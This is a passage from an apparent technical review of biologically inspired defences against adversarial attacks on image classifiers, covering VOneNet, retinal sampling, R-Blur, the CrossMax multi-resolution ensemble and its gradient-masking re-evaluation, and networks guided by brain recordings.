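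This classifier failed more often on weaker attacks because the two clouds of responses overlapped. If a perturbed image produces a response that the clean image could just as well have produced, the later layers cannot reliably treat the two differently. With stronger attacks, the clouds separated and the network's accuracy fell.

A rough calculation shows why the protection is limited to small changes. Suppose an attack raises a cell's average response from 0.324 to 0.334. The shift is less than 2% of the noise's standard deviation, too small to detect in that cell. But the noise is independent from cell to cell, while the attacker can coordinate the shifts. Over 10,000 cells, such shifts add up to 1.8 standard deviations of the summed noise, and over all 1.6 million cells, to about 22. The same accumulation of tiny changes makes a linear classifier vulnerable.

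Adversarial training limits how much a perturbation changes the network's representation, whereas the VOneNet's noise hides a change that still occurs. The researchers perturbed single images in many ways within a budget of 8/255 and measured the width of the resulting set of representations at each layer, defined as R · √D, where R is the set's radius and D its effective number of dimensions. The width stayed roughly stable from layer to layer in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but grew in both the VOneNet and the undefended network. At small budgets, however, the VOneNet's responses to perturbed images were about as spread out as its noisy responses to the clean ones.

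More noise hides larger perturbations, but it also makes images of different classes overlap. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell as the noise increased. In speech-recognition networks with noise added after a model of the inner ear, accuracy under attack peaked at a moderate noise level. At that level, these networks were only slightly less robust than an adversarially trained one.

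Dapello and colleagues also replaced the VOneBlock's noise with Gaussian noise of constant variance. The network performed about as well as before, both with and without attacks, so the defence does not seem to depend on the particular statistics of neural firing.

### The dispute over VOneNet's robustness

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, ran AutoAttack on 118 image classifiers to test whether those that more closely resemble biological vision are more robust. They excluded all seven VOne models in their collection because they could not run AutoAttack on them. They attribute this to altered or masked gradients and suspect that earlier results overestimated these models' robustness.

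This is a reason for doubt but not a successful attack, and Hoak and colleagues report no robust accuracy for the seven models. The noise alone makes VOneNets hard to evaluate with a standard test, and RobustBench excludes randomized networks for similar reasons. The 2020 tests also produced gradients useful enough to reduce accuracy to zero at large perturbation budgets.

Shah, Kashaf and Raj (2023) got a less favourable result when they tested a VOneBlock as a comparison for their own front end in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*. They made the network deterministic by drawing the noise once and reusing it for every image, then attacked it with 25 steps of APGD, the improved version of PGD that AutoAttack uses. On ImageNet, the network with a VOneBlock averaged 11.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 0.1% for an undefended network and 43.5% for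 an adversarially trained one. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.004, almost the same as the 1/255 used in 2020, the VOneBlock network's accuracy was about 9%.

The 11.9% and the original 51.1% are not directly comparable, because Shah and colleagues used a different back end, based on an 18-layer ResNet, and budgets from about 0.5/255 to 2/255. Frozen noise is also easier to attack than noise that changes on every run. Shah and colleagues' result still makes it doubtful that a VOneBlock offers much protection beyond 1/255.

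The evidence supports some real robustness to very small perturbations, but the published 51.1% is best read as an upper bound. A stronger test would keep the noise on, average many more than ten gradients per step, add a query-based attack and classify each final image several times. It would also include the usual budget of 4/255, to allow comparison with published AutoAttack results for adversarial training.

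### Sampling the image as the retina does

Dapello and colleagues suggested extending their front end to model the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN). A 2025 method instead uses a model of the LGN as a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss. Most related work models the retina.

Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues (2020) tested two designs in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*. The first samples the image densely near a chosen fixation point and sparsely far from it, which enlarges the centre and compresses the surroundings. The second imitates V1, where cells at each position respond to patterns of several sizes. It crops four squares around the fixation point, from 40 to 240 pixels wide, resizes them all to 40 × 40 pixels and passes each through its own branch of the network. Both designs repeat the process at five preset fixation points and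 average the class scores.

Retinal sampling did not reduce clean accuracy. On ImageNet it reached 62.9%, compared with 59.5% for the standard network and 61.3% for a network that averaged five ordinary crops. The design with four scales reached 56.3%.

Both designs improved accuracy under PGD by up to about 30 percentage points at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.02 (about 5/255) or less. The size of the gain depended on the attack and the dataset, and most tests used subsets of ImageNet with only 10 or 100 classes. At larger budgets, the designs produced little or no gain. On CIFAR-10, both were less robust than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

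Vuyyuru and colleagues passed gradients through the whole front end and checked for signs of gradient masking. Iterative attacks did at least as much damage as single-step ones, white-box attacks were more effective than transfer and query-based attacks, and very large perturbation budgets reduced accuracy to zero. Increasing PGD to as many as 1,000 steps lowered accuracy only slightly further. These checks make the gains at small budgets more credible than those of many earlier defences.

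The researchers also tried shrinking and re-enlarging the image uniformly, which made the network slightly less robust. They therefore credit the uneven sampling for the gain in robustness and speculate that it leads the network to use larger features. The benefit may depend on having few classes. When Shah and colleagues tested retinal sampling on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, their network kept about 8% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.002 and none at 0.004.

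### Blurring and fading away from the point of gaze

Shah and colleagues designed R-Blur, a front end that keeps the picture's geometry but lowers its quality away from the fixation point. It first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.125. It then makes a colour copy and a grey copy, blurs both more strongly with distance from the fixation point, and mixes them so that the colour fades towards the edges. The blur's standard deviation reaches about 11 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. During training, the fixation point is random. At test time, a second network predicts five points where a person would probably look, and the classifier averages its scores over them.

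Shah and colleagues compared R-Blur with other defences on ImageNet:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under APGD | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 0.1% | 33.6% |
| Retinal sampling | 67.7% | 2.2% | 32.5% |
| VOneBlock | 68.7% | 11.9% | 35.8% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 0.008 | 61.3% | 43.5% | 34.2% |

R-Blur was the most robust of the three biological front ends, but adversarially trained networks were more than twice as accurate under attack and slightly more accurate on clean images. They were less accurate than R-Blur on images with ordinary damage. R-Blur's accuracy under the APGD attack fell from 35% at a perturbation budget of 0.002 to 18% at 0.004 and 2% or 3% at 0.008, so it too protects mainly against very small changes.

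As with VOneNet, the noise contributed the most to robustness. On a ten-class dataset with adversarial perturbations of up to 0.008, the full system had 44% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 11% without the noise, 17% without the blur and 34% with a single fixation at the centre. Blurring the whole image equally, without noise, gave 5%.

Some tests show little sign of gradient masking. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by at most 3 points more than APGD did, and averaging ten gradients per step made no difference. Replacing R-Blur's gradient with that of the identity function made the attack much weaker, so the true gradient was useful to the attacker.

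But the researchers predicted the fixation points from the clean images and didn't change them during the attack. Someone attacking the complete system could also alter the image to move these points to less informative places. A defender can avoid this problem by using five preset points, which worked as well as predicted ones and ran almost four times faster.

Shah and colleagues also call R-Blur certifiably robust. They obtained the certificates by applying the voting procedure of Cohen and colleagues, so the guarantee covers the result of the vote, not R-Blur's ordinary predictions. When the noise in the vote matched the training noise, a network trained on noise alone did slightly better than R-Blur. When the vote used twice as much noise, R-Blur's certified accuracy on ImageNet was more than 10 points higher than that network's at a radius of about 1, which suggests that R-Blur helps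 a network tolerate noise levels it did not train on.

### The gap-junction filter

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, model a different feature of the retina. Its light-sensitive cells are linked by gap junctions, small channels through which electric current flows between neighbours. In their filter, every pixel drives one model cell, whose voltage V follows

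c · dVᵢ/dt = −g_L(Vᵢ − E_L) + Σⱼ g(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ.

c is the cell's capacitance, and Iᵢ is the current that the pixel produces. The first term on the right pulls the voltage towards a resting value E_L, and the sum pulls it towards the voltages of neighbouring cells, with a strength set by g. The filter simulates 300 milliseconds, rescales each cell's peak voltage and passes the results to an ordinary network. Because the equation is linear, each voltage before the peak step is a weighted combination of nearby pixels, much as in a blur.

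On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, three networks with this filter kept between 44% and 68% accuracy under 30 steps of PGD with perturbations limited to 0.03. When trained on images with random black and white pixels added, two of them kept 83% and 85%, which would be higher than the accuracy of the best adversarially trained networks on RobustBench.

These figures come from a much weaker attack. Yue and colleagues made the adversarial images using the gradients of the classifier alone, then passed them through the filter. Athalye and colleagues had already found that an attack can fail completely if it leaves out the defence while searching. A single-step attack with a budget of 0.015 reduced the accuracy of the two highest-scoring networks to 76% and 79%. It did more damage than 30 steps of PGD with twice the budget, which is one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues describe.

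Yue and colleagues then rewrote the filter as a network of 600 layers, one for each time step, so that gradients could pass through it. Attacks using these gradients succeeded, and the perturbations resembled those that fool an undefended network. The researchers conclude that the filter probably masks the true gradient.

They defend the biological relevance of the original result by noting that the cortex sends no signals back to the retina, so no error signal could reach the retina either. That may matter for how a brain learns, but a white-box attacker can still calculate the gradient from the filter's equations.

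## The multi-resolution ensemble of 2024

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence inspired by human vision. The eye moves constantly and sees sharply only at the centre of gaze, so the brain never works from a single still picture. Their classifier similarly receives several blurred, shifted and noisy copies of an image at once. It makes a prediction from each of many layers and combines these predictions in a vote that limits the influence of any one layer. They reported robust accuracy close to or above that of the best adversarially trained networks. Three months later, another group found that the defence masks its gradients.

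### Several copies of one image

The defence prepares a CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 image as follows.

1. Make copies of the 32 × 32 image at 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, and keep the original as a fourth version.
2. Enlarge the small copies to 32 × 32 again, which leaves them blurred.
3. Add random noise to each version, shift it by up to three pixels, and slightly change its contrast and colour at random.
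4. Stack the four versions into one input with 12 colour channels instead of three.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan took a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its first and last layers to fit the new input and classes, and trained it on these stacks for a few passes through the data. The learning rate had to be very small. Larger rates could also give good clean accuracy, but little robustness.

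The random shifts imitate microsaccades, small involuntary eye movements of about 2 to 100 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). The centre of the eye can resolve about 1 arcminute, so even the smallest microsaccade shifts the image by at least one "pixel". The standard explanation is that microsaccades refresh the cells of the retina and stop the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesise that they also make vision more robust. The different resolutions imitate larger eye movements, which move an object towards or away from the centre of gaze, so the brain receives it with varying amounts of blur and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested these ideas only on artificial networks.

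### Predictions from inner layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear probe on each layer of an ordinary ResNet-152 to find out what an attack does inside a network. A linear probe is a single linear layer that predicts the class from that layer's representation while the network stays fixed. They then attacked the network's final answer with a budget of 8/255. Most probes remained almost as accurate as before, and the probability of the attacker's target class rose only in the last few layers. If the attack made the network label a dog as a car, most of the inner representations still resembled those of a dog.

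They also attacked individual probes. Attacks on an early layer mainly fooled other early layers, and the same held for middle and late layers. They concluded that fooling many layers at once is harder for an attacker.

The experiment supports this only indirectly. Each attack's objective involved only a single layer. An attacker who knows about the vote can target all the layers together, and these results do not show how often that would work.

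### A vote worked by hand

The usual way to combine predictions is to average the class scores, which allows one layer with an extreme score to decide the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's alternative, CrossMax, takes its inspiration from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. It has three steps:

1. For each layer, subtract the layer's highest score from all its scores.
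2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any layer now gives it.
3. Take the median value for each class, and choose the class with the highest median.

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat and completely fooled the late layer, but not the other two:

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Late | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| Average | 3.7 | 6 | 0 |

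The average gives "dog". CrossMax's first step turns the three rows into (0, −3, −4), (0, −2, −5) and (−12, 0, −14). The second step leaves the cat and dog columns unchanged, because their highest values are already 0, and adds 4 to the ship column, making it 0, −1 and −10. The medians are 0 for cat, −2 for dog and −1 for ship, so the answer is "cat". Even if the attacker raised the late layer's dog score from 14 to 1,000, the medians would stay the same.

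Because the early and middle layers give "ship" similar low values, the second step has the odd side effect of putting it ahead of "dog" in the final ranking, even though no layer ranks "ship" first.

The median suits an ensemble of equally good networks. Early layers classify poorly, so the defence uses the second- or third-highest value instead when it combines predictions from different layers. With the third-highest value, fooling one or two layers cannot raise the score for "dog" to match the score for "cat", but fooling three can.

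Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured the effect of the vote, CrossMax, by combining ten separately trained ResNet-18 networks, each fragile on its own, and running two of AutoAttack's attacks on the ensemble. At a perturbation budget of 6/255 on CIFAR-10, the ensemble kept 17 times as much accuracy with CrossMax as with averaging. At 4/255, it kept 22% accuracy with both of CrossMax's subtractions, 4% with neither and 0% with the two in reverse order.

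### The claimed robustness

The table gives the accuracies that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported for the ResNet-152. They used the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. "Layer vote" means CrossMax over the network's layers, and the last entry combines three such networks.

| Version | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
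| Multi-resolution input only | 89.2% | 41.4% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
| With layer vote | 87.1% | 53.1% | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Three networks with layer vote | 90.2% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 48.2% |
| Input only, adversarially trained | 87.2% | 46.9% | 62.7% | 37.5% |
| Layer vote, adversarially trained | 84.6% | 67.9% | 58.9% | 47.9% |
| Three networks, adversarially trained | 87.0% | 78.1% | 61.2% | 51.3% |

The best earlier networks had 73.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100. In an accompanying post, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024), Fort estimated that the method used 100 to 1,000 times less compute than competing methods. The ResNet-152 had the benefit of ImageNet pretraining, but a smaller network trained only on CIFAR-10 reportedly reached 64.1%.

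These figures were uncertain even before anyone designed a stronger attack. The CIFAR-10 figures in the table come from 128 images, so their sampling error is about 4 percentage points, as large as the claimed lead over the previous best.

The measured accuracy also depends on how successful attacks are counted. The paper's headline figures come from passing the attacked images through the network again, presumably with new random noise. The paper also lists lower accuracies recorded during the attack. For three networks without adversarial training on CIFAR-100, the accuracy during the attack was 37.3%, below the previous best of 42.7%. The lower figure is not necessarily the right one because, as with diffusion purifiers, an attack that stops at the first misclassification may count errors caused by a chance draw of the noise.

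### Attacks that look like the target class

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also showed what attacks on their network look like. With a very large perturbation budget of 128/255, a targeted attack turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle. Another turned a white cloud into a snowy mountain. When they started from a plain grey square and followed the gradient towards each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the resulting images resembled the classes.

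Other networks also assigned some of these pictures to the intended class. An adversarially trained network and an undefended one both classified a generated apple as an apple. When apples were generated from either of those two networks, only the network they came from classified them as apples.

This seemed to be strong evidence against gradient masking. Masked gradients are usually zero or random, so following them should leave the image unchanged or add noise. Researchers also associated recognisable gradients with adversarially trained networks, whose robustness had held up in repeated tests. Fort and Lakshminarayanan went further and proposed that if attacks on a network typically make sense to people, the network will also be robust.

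They also checked whether the vote was masking gradients. In an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, they replaced the second-highest value in the last step of CrossMax with an average, and robust accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They argued that masking would have caused a larger drop. But a drop of 19 points is compatible with partial masking, and both versions kept the random noise, so this check could not show whether the noise was also masking gradients.

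### How the noise and the vote masked gradients

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, 2024) found that the ensemble's apparent robustness came from both its randomness and its vote.

The vote worked by hand shows how CrossMax can mislead an attack. The early and middle layers both give cat their highest score, so the first step subtracts that score from itself. The result is 0 and stays 0 when the image changes slightly, so the gradient of cat's final score is zero. Dog's final score of −2 depends only on the middle layer, so its gradient contains no information about how to fool the early one. Once the attack has changed the middle layer enough, a different layer determines the score and the gradient changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented this switching as a strength because it keeps changing the attacker's target. But much like k-winners-take-all,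 it makes the gradient a poor guide without removing the adversarial examples.

Random noise and random shifts of the image add to the problem. The noise has a standard deviation of up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, about six times the attacker's budget. The attacker can use the remedies from the 2018 re-test against both the randomness and the vote, averaging gradients over many random draws and computing them through a smoother substitute for the vote.

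### The re-evaluation and its error

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues first reported in November 2024 that their attack had reduced robust accuracy almost to zero. Fort could not reproduce this and found a mistake in their code, which he describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds and clipped the change in each round to 8/255, but it measured that change from the previous round's result instead of the original image. The total change grew to about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and could reach 160/255 after twenty. The attackers confirmed the error in December, and Tramèr apologised publicly.

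The corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, from February 2025, gives these figures for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Dataset | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the corrected adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 14% |

The attackers tested a single network that Fort had released, not the combination of three networks behind the 71.9% claim. They used 100 images per dataset, so each of the lower figures has a sampling error of about 3 points, which is far too small to affect the conclusion that most of the reported robustness was an artifact of a weak attack.

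### Fort's response

Fort replied in January 2025, before the corrected figures appeared. He ran his own adaptive attack within the proper budget on a stronger version that used all 54 layers of the ResNet-152. He measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, which does not contradict the 14% because the networks and attacks differ. His figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and is well below the 48% originally claimed.

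Fort also argued that some successful attacks shouldn't count against the network, because they change what people see. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience attacked pictures of a house and of the sea, with a short list of possible classes. Most people chose "road" and "mountain", the same wrong answers as the network.

This shows that a change of 8/255 can alter what a small picture appears to depict, but two selected images are not enough to tell how often this happens. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would still agree with the original label on about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. If a similar share applies here, changes in what people see can explain only a small part of the fall from 62% to 11%.

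### Why recognisable attacks were poor evidence

An attack that turns a cloud into a mountain shows that the gradient points towards one meaningful way of changing the answer. Robustness requires that no change within the budget alters the answer, including changes that mean nothing to people, which the gradient can miss. Most of the pictures also came from budgets many times larger than 8/255, where the gradient only has to be roughly right.

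Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own experiments suggest that the recognisable shapes may have come from the attack method. They attacked an unmodified CLIP, a network that matches images with text. A plain attack towards a description of Cambridge University produced noise. When they added random noise and shifts during the attack, the outlines of buildings appeared. When they also built the perturbation from many resolutions, they got a clear picture. Similar attacks on seven pretrained ImageNet classifiers also produced recognisable images.

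Those experiments used the noise, shifts and resolutions as part of the attack, whereas the defence builds them into the network's input stage, so every gradient passes through them. As a result, fine patterns that a small shift or blur would destroy contribute less to the gradient, and broad shapes contribute more. This can make the gradient look meaningful even if the network is not robust.

### The untested adversarially trained version

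The defence kept 11% and 14% accuracy under the corrected attack. An undefended network would keep almost none at 8/255, so these figures probably reflect some real robustness, which the network gained without adversarial training. The best adversarially trained networks on RobustBench keep 75.3% and 44.8% on the same two datasets.

The highest claimed figures, 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and 51.3% on CIFAR-100, are for the adversarially trained version. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues did not test it because its authors had not released it, and Fort's reply gives no result for it under adaptive attack. It may well be more robust than the network they attacked. But Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained it only briefly and only on single-step attacks, and it contains the same noise and vote that masked gradients in the other network. The 2020 re-test of thirteen defences also found that adding a new defence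 to adversarial training often made a network less robust than adversarial training alone.

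## Networks trained to match activity in the visual cortex

Neural guidance trains a network on its usual task while also making it predict recorded or modelled brain responses to images. The network might then learn whatever makes biological vision robust, even though nobody knows exactly what that is. This method leaves the network's design almost unchanged, whereas the VOneBlock copies the primary visual cortex with fixed filters and the multi-resolution ensemble imitates eye movements.

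The approach draws on a theory of the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition. DiCarlo and Cox proposed in 2007 that each area makes the representation of an object more stable under changes in position, size or viewpoint, and easier to separate from other objects with a flat boundary. If they are right, a network trained to match a late area should be harder to fool than one trained to match an early area.

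### The two-part loss

In the most direct form of neural guidance, the network has two output layers on top of its shared layers. The task head predicts the class and the neural head predicts the brain's response. For an image x with label y, the shared layers produce a representation z, and training minimises

E[ L(f_task(z), y) + α · ‖f_neural(z) − g(x)‖² ],

where g(x) is the target brain response and α sets the weight of the second term.

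Suppose the task head gives a dog picture a 90% probability of "dog", for a loss of 0.11. If the target response is (1.0, −0.5) and the neural head predicts (0.6, −0.2), the squared error is 0.25. With α = 0.5, the total loss is about 0.23. The gradients of both terms pass back into the shared layers, so the representation has to support both classifying images and predicting neural responses.

This loss has no term for perturbations, so any gain in robustness is a side effect. The neural head can also give zero weight to an activation that responds only to a fragile pattern of pixels and still predict brain activity perfectly, while the task head uses that activation. Training the network to match brain activity therefore adds brain-like information without necessarily removing the information that an attacker exploits.

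### Recordings from mice and monkeys

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) avoided a neural head partly because a linear output layer can compensate for large differences between the network's representation and the brain's. Instead, they trained the network to have similar representations for the same pairs of images as the brain.

The researchers recorded from the primary visual cortex of mice, where genetic tools allowed them to measure about 8,000 neurons at once. In each session, a mouse viewed 5,100 greyscale ImageNet pictures for half a second each, and 100 of these were shown ten times. They then calculated the similarity of two images as follows.

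1. Multiply each neuron's response by its signal-to-noise ratio, so that unreliable neurons count for less.
2. Subtract the average response to all images, and scale the result for each image to a vector of length 1.
3. Take the inner product of the two vectors. It is 1 if the images produce the same pattern of activity, and lower if the patterns differ.

Similarities calculated from single viewings were very noisy and correlated at only 0.39 with similarities averaged over repeated viewings. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict each neuron's response from the picture, the mouse's pupil and its running speed. Similarities calculated from these predictions correlated at 0.73 with the averaged ones.

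The guidance term for a pair of images was

( arctanh S_network − arctanh S_brain )²,

where each S is a similarity. The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1. A network similarity of 0.9 instead of 0.8 costs about 14 times as much as 0.1 instead of 0, so the term is strictest about pairs that the brain represents almost identically. S_network was a weighted average over five layers with learned weights. In most runs, training put all the weight on a single layer, usually an early one.

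Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on greyscale CIFAR-10 images in this way, which roughly doubled the training time. Under the heaviest random noise they tested, the guided network was about 50% accurate, compared with about 20% for an unguided one. Using similarities taken directly from the recordings, without the predictive network, improved robustness less.

The researchers measured each network's adversarial robustness by searching for the smallest change to each of 1,000 test images that would fool it. The table gives the median size of these changes, with colour values scaled between 0 and 1.

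| Source of the similarities | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| A layer of VGG-19, an ordinary image classifier | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse cortex, shuffled between image pairs | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse cortex | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

Guidance by the mouse cortex helped most, but shuffled similarities, which contain no information about particular images, produced about half the gain. The remaining effect is small. With a median of 0.0034, an attacker could fool the network on half the images with changes of less than 1/255. For comparison, Li and colleagues give a median of 0.029, or about 7.4/255, for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

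They tuned the step sizes and number of steps of their attacks separately for each network, and later repeated the tests with six more attacks. This makes gradient masking less likely but doesn't rule it out. They also suggested combining neural guidance with adversarial training, but did not report testing this.

Li and colleagues expected guidance by areas beyond V1 to work better. In 2022 Dapello, Kar and colleagues trained networks to match activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, at the far end of the ventral stream. They reported that the networks became more robust to attack and behaved more like people. They did not compare successive areas of the human ventral stream.

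### Human brain scans as a training target

*Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI measures a signal related to blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels, and cannot record single neurons. The pattern across an area's voxels serves as that area's representation of an image.

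The brain recordings came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of high-resolution scans. The main analysis used one participant, who had viewed 9,841 different photographs, most of them three times. That is far too few images to train a classifier, and they were not ImageNet pictures. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to stand in for each brain area:

1. Average the participant's responses to each photograph, and compress each area's voxel pattern to its main components.
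2. Train a ResNet-18 on 8,859 photographs to predict this compressed pattern, and test it on the other 982.
3. Freeze this predictor and run it on ImageNet pictures, which gives a predicted brain response for every training image.
4. Train a second ResNet-18, with a task head and a neural head, to classify the pictures and match the predicted responses.
5. Remove the neural head and attack the classifier.

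The classifier had to distinguish 50 ImageNet classes, which Shao and colleagues chose because they resembled what the participant had seen. They trained one guided network for each of seven areas. The noise ceiling in the table is the average share of a voxel's variation that comes from the image rather than measurement noise.

| Area | Associated with | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Low-level details | 31.1% |
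| V2 | Low-level details, texture | 29.9% |
| V4 | Early signs of tolerance to changes in an object | 31.8% |
| VO (ventral occipital) | Objects | 31.6% |
| PHC (posterior parahippocampal) | Scenes | 30.0% |
| LO (lateral occipital) | Overall shape | 29.3% |
| TO (temporal occipital) | Motion, three-dimensional shape | 43.0% |

Four comparison networks had the same basic architecture. The first had no neural head. The second learned to match the outputs of an untrained predictor with random weights, which tests whether any additional training target would help. The other two learned to match the trained V1 and TO predictors' outputs for a different, randomly chosen image, so their targets had the statistics of brain activity but were unrelated to the input image.

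### Robustness rises along the ventral stream

The four comparison networks were about equally vulnerable to PGD under an ℓ∞ budget, and all seven guided networks were less vulnerable. Guidance by V1 and V2 helped least, and by about the same amount. The benefit increased through V4, LO, VO and PHC, and was greatest with TO.

Shao and colleagues found the same order with the single-step attack, AutoAttack and two ℓ2 attacks. The order also held on CIFAR-100, though the gains were smaller. They also removed both heads and fed the guided networks' features to a program that writes captions. Networks guided by later areas were again more robust to attack, so the benefit was not specific to the original classification layer.

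These results are given as normalised accuracy, which is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. A network with 80% clean accuracy and 40% accuracy under attack has a normalised accuracy of 50%, while one with 60% and 33% has a normalised accuracy of 55%. The second appears more robust, although it classifies fewer attacked images correctly. A later analysis in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used unnormalised accuracy and averaged the guided networks over five training runs. Robustness still rose from early to late areas, so normalisation is unlikely to have produced the pattern.

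Differences in the quality of the brain data are harder to rule out. TO had both the highest noise ceiling and the most accurate predictor, so it may have ranked first partly because its training signal was cleaner. The noise ceilings of the other six areas are nearly equal, so they cannot explain why V4, LO, VO and PHC did better than V1 and V2. In three more participants, the exact order varied, but later areas still helped more than early ones. Across all four participants, better data generally went with greater robustness, especially for the later areas. However, V1 and V2 did not improve robustness more than the later areas did, even when V1 and V2 had higher noise ceilings.

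TO is also an awkward endpoint for a theory of the ventral stream because researchers seldom study this motion-sensitive area in connection with object recognition, though it may overlap with a region that processes shape. Because fMRI signals build up over seconds, the response measured in V1 can include feedback from later areas as well as V1's first reaction to the image. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of the two helped the V1-guided network.

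The comparison networks show that the guidance must contain information about the image, but not that this information has to come from a brain. Late visual areas group images by content, and so do the features in an ordinary classifier's last layers, so a network guided by those features would be a useful further control. Li and colleagues included one such control for mouse V1, in which VGG-19's features gave less robustness than the mouse data.

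### Measuring smoothness

To test whether guided networks had become smoother, Shao and colleagues defined a smoothness score for the neighbourhood of an image:

exp( −max ‖∇ₓℓ(x′)‖₂ ), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where ℓ is the classification loss. The score uses the steepest slope within the neighbourhood, so it would detect a cliff that the gradient at the original image misses. A largest gradient of 0.5 gives a score of 0.61, and a gradient of 5 gives 0.007. In practice, Shao and colleagues ran PGD to find a point with high loss and measured the gradient there. The loss may be steeper elsewhere in the neighbourhood, so the true score could be lower.

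The guided networks were smoother than the comparison networks at every neighbourhood size. The networks ranked in the same order for smoothness as for robustness, except that the V2-guided network was slightly less smooth than the V1-guided one.

Neural guidance may therefore be just a laborious way to smooth a network. To test this, Shao and colleagues trained five more networks without brain data, each with a different amount of weight decay. They chose the amounts so that the smoothness scores covered a similar range to those of the guided networks. Stronger weight decay made the networks smoother and more robust to PGD.

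They then used the unguided network to make adversarial examples and tested both groups on them. At similar smoothness scores, the guided networks classified more of these examples correctly than the weight-decay networks. The guided networks' accuracy also depended less on smoothness. Shao and colleagues conclude that smoothness alone cannot explain the guided networks' resistance and call neural guidance a "qualitatively different and superior approach" to conventional methods.

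The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. Weight decay only weakly controls a network's Lipschitz constant, and the comparison did not include adversarial training, an input-gradient penalty or a Lipschitz-bounded network. It therefore cannot show that neural guidance is better than smoothing in general.

Networks with equal smoothness scores also may not be equally robust to a white-box attack. Suppose a network confidently misclassifies an attacked image with a loss gradient of 4, which gives a smoothness score of 0.018. Halving all the class scores reduces the gradient to about 2 and raises the smoothness score to 0.135, but every image remains exactly as easy to attack. Weight decay can shrink class scores this way. A fairer match would also account for the margin.

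The transfer attack also put the weight-decay networks at a disadvantage, because such attacks work best when the target resembles the network on which the attacker made the examples. The weight-decay networks had the same architecture and task as that source network and differed only in how strongly training penalised large weights. The result shows that the guided networks have different weaknesses from the unguided one, but not how many. An attacker could also train a guided network as the source. Comparing the guided and weight-decay networks under PGD and AutoAttack at matched smoothness would test the claim more directly.

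### Shape and texture

People usually recognise objects by shape, whereas many image classifiers rely heavily on texture. Researchers measure this preference with composite images, such as a llama's outline filled with broccoli texture. The label "llama" counts as a shape-based classification and "broccoli" as a texture-based one. A network's shape bias is the proportion of these classifications that are shape-based, excluding images given any other label.

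In tests by Shao and colleagues, the comparison networks mostly chose the texture. Guided networks chose the shape more often, particularly when the guidance came from later areas. Strong weight decay increased the shape bias somewhat, but not to the level of networks guided by those areas.

Networks with similar smoothness made different decisions, which is further evidence that guidance and weight decay have different effects. It is weaker evidence about the cause of robustness. Shape bias also excludes errors, so a network that gives 20 shape answers, 20 texture answers and 60 wrong ones has the same 50% bias as one that gives 50 shape answers, 50 texture answers and no wrong ones. A network with a higher shape bias therefore does not necessarily recognise more shapes.

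### Representational similarity analysis

Shao and colleagues also asked whether guidance rearranged the network's representations. Individual activations in two networks do not correspond, so they can't be compared one by one. Representational similarity analysis compares the distances between images instead:

1. Run the same set of images through both networks and record each image's representation at a chosen layer.
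2. Within each network, calculate the distance between the representations of every pair of images.
3. Rank the pairs by distance in each network, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's ρ).

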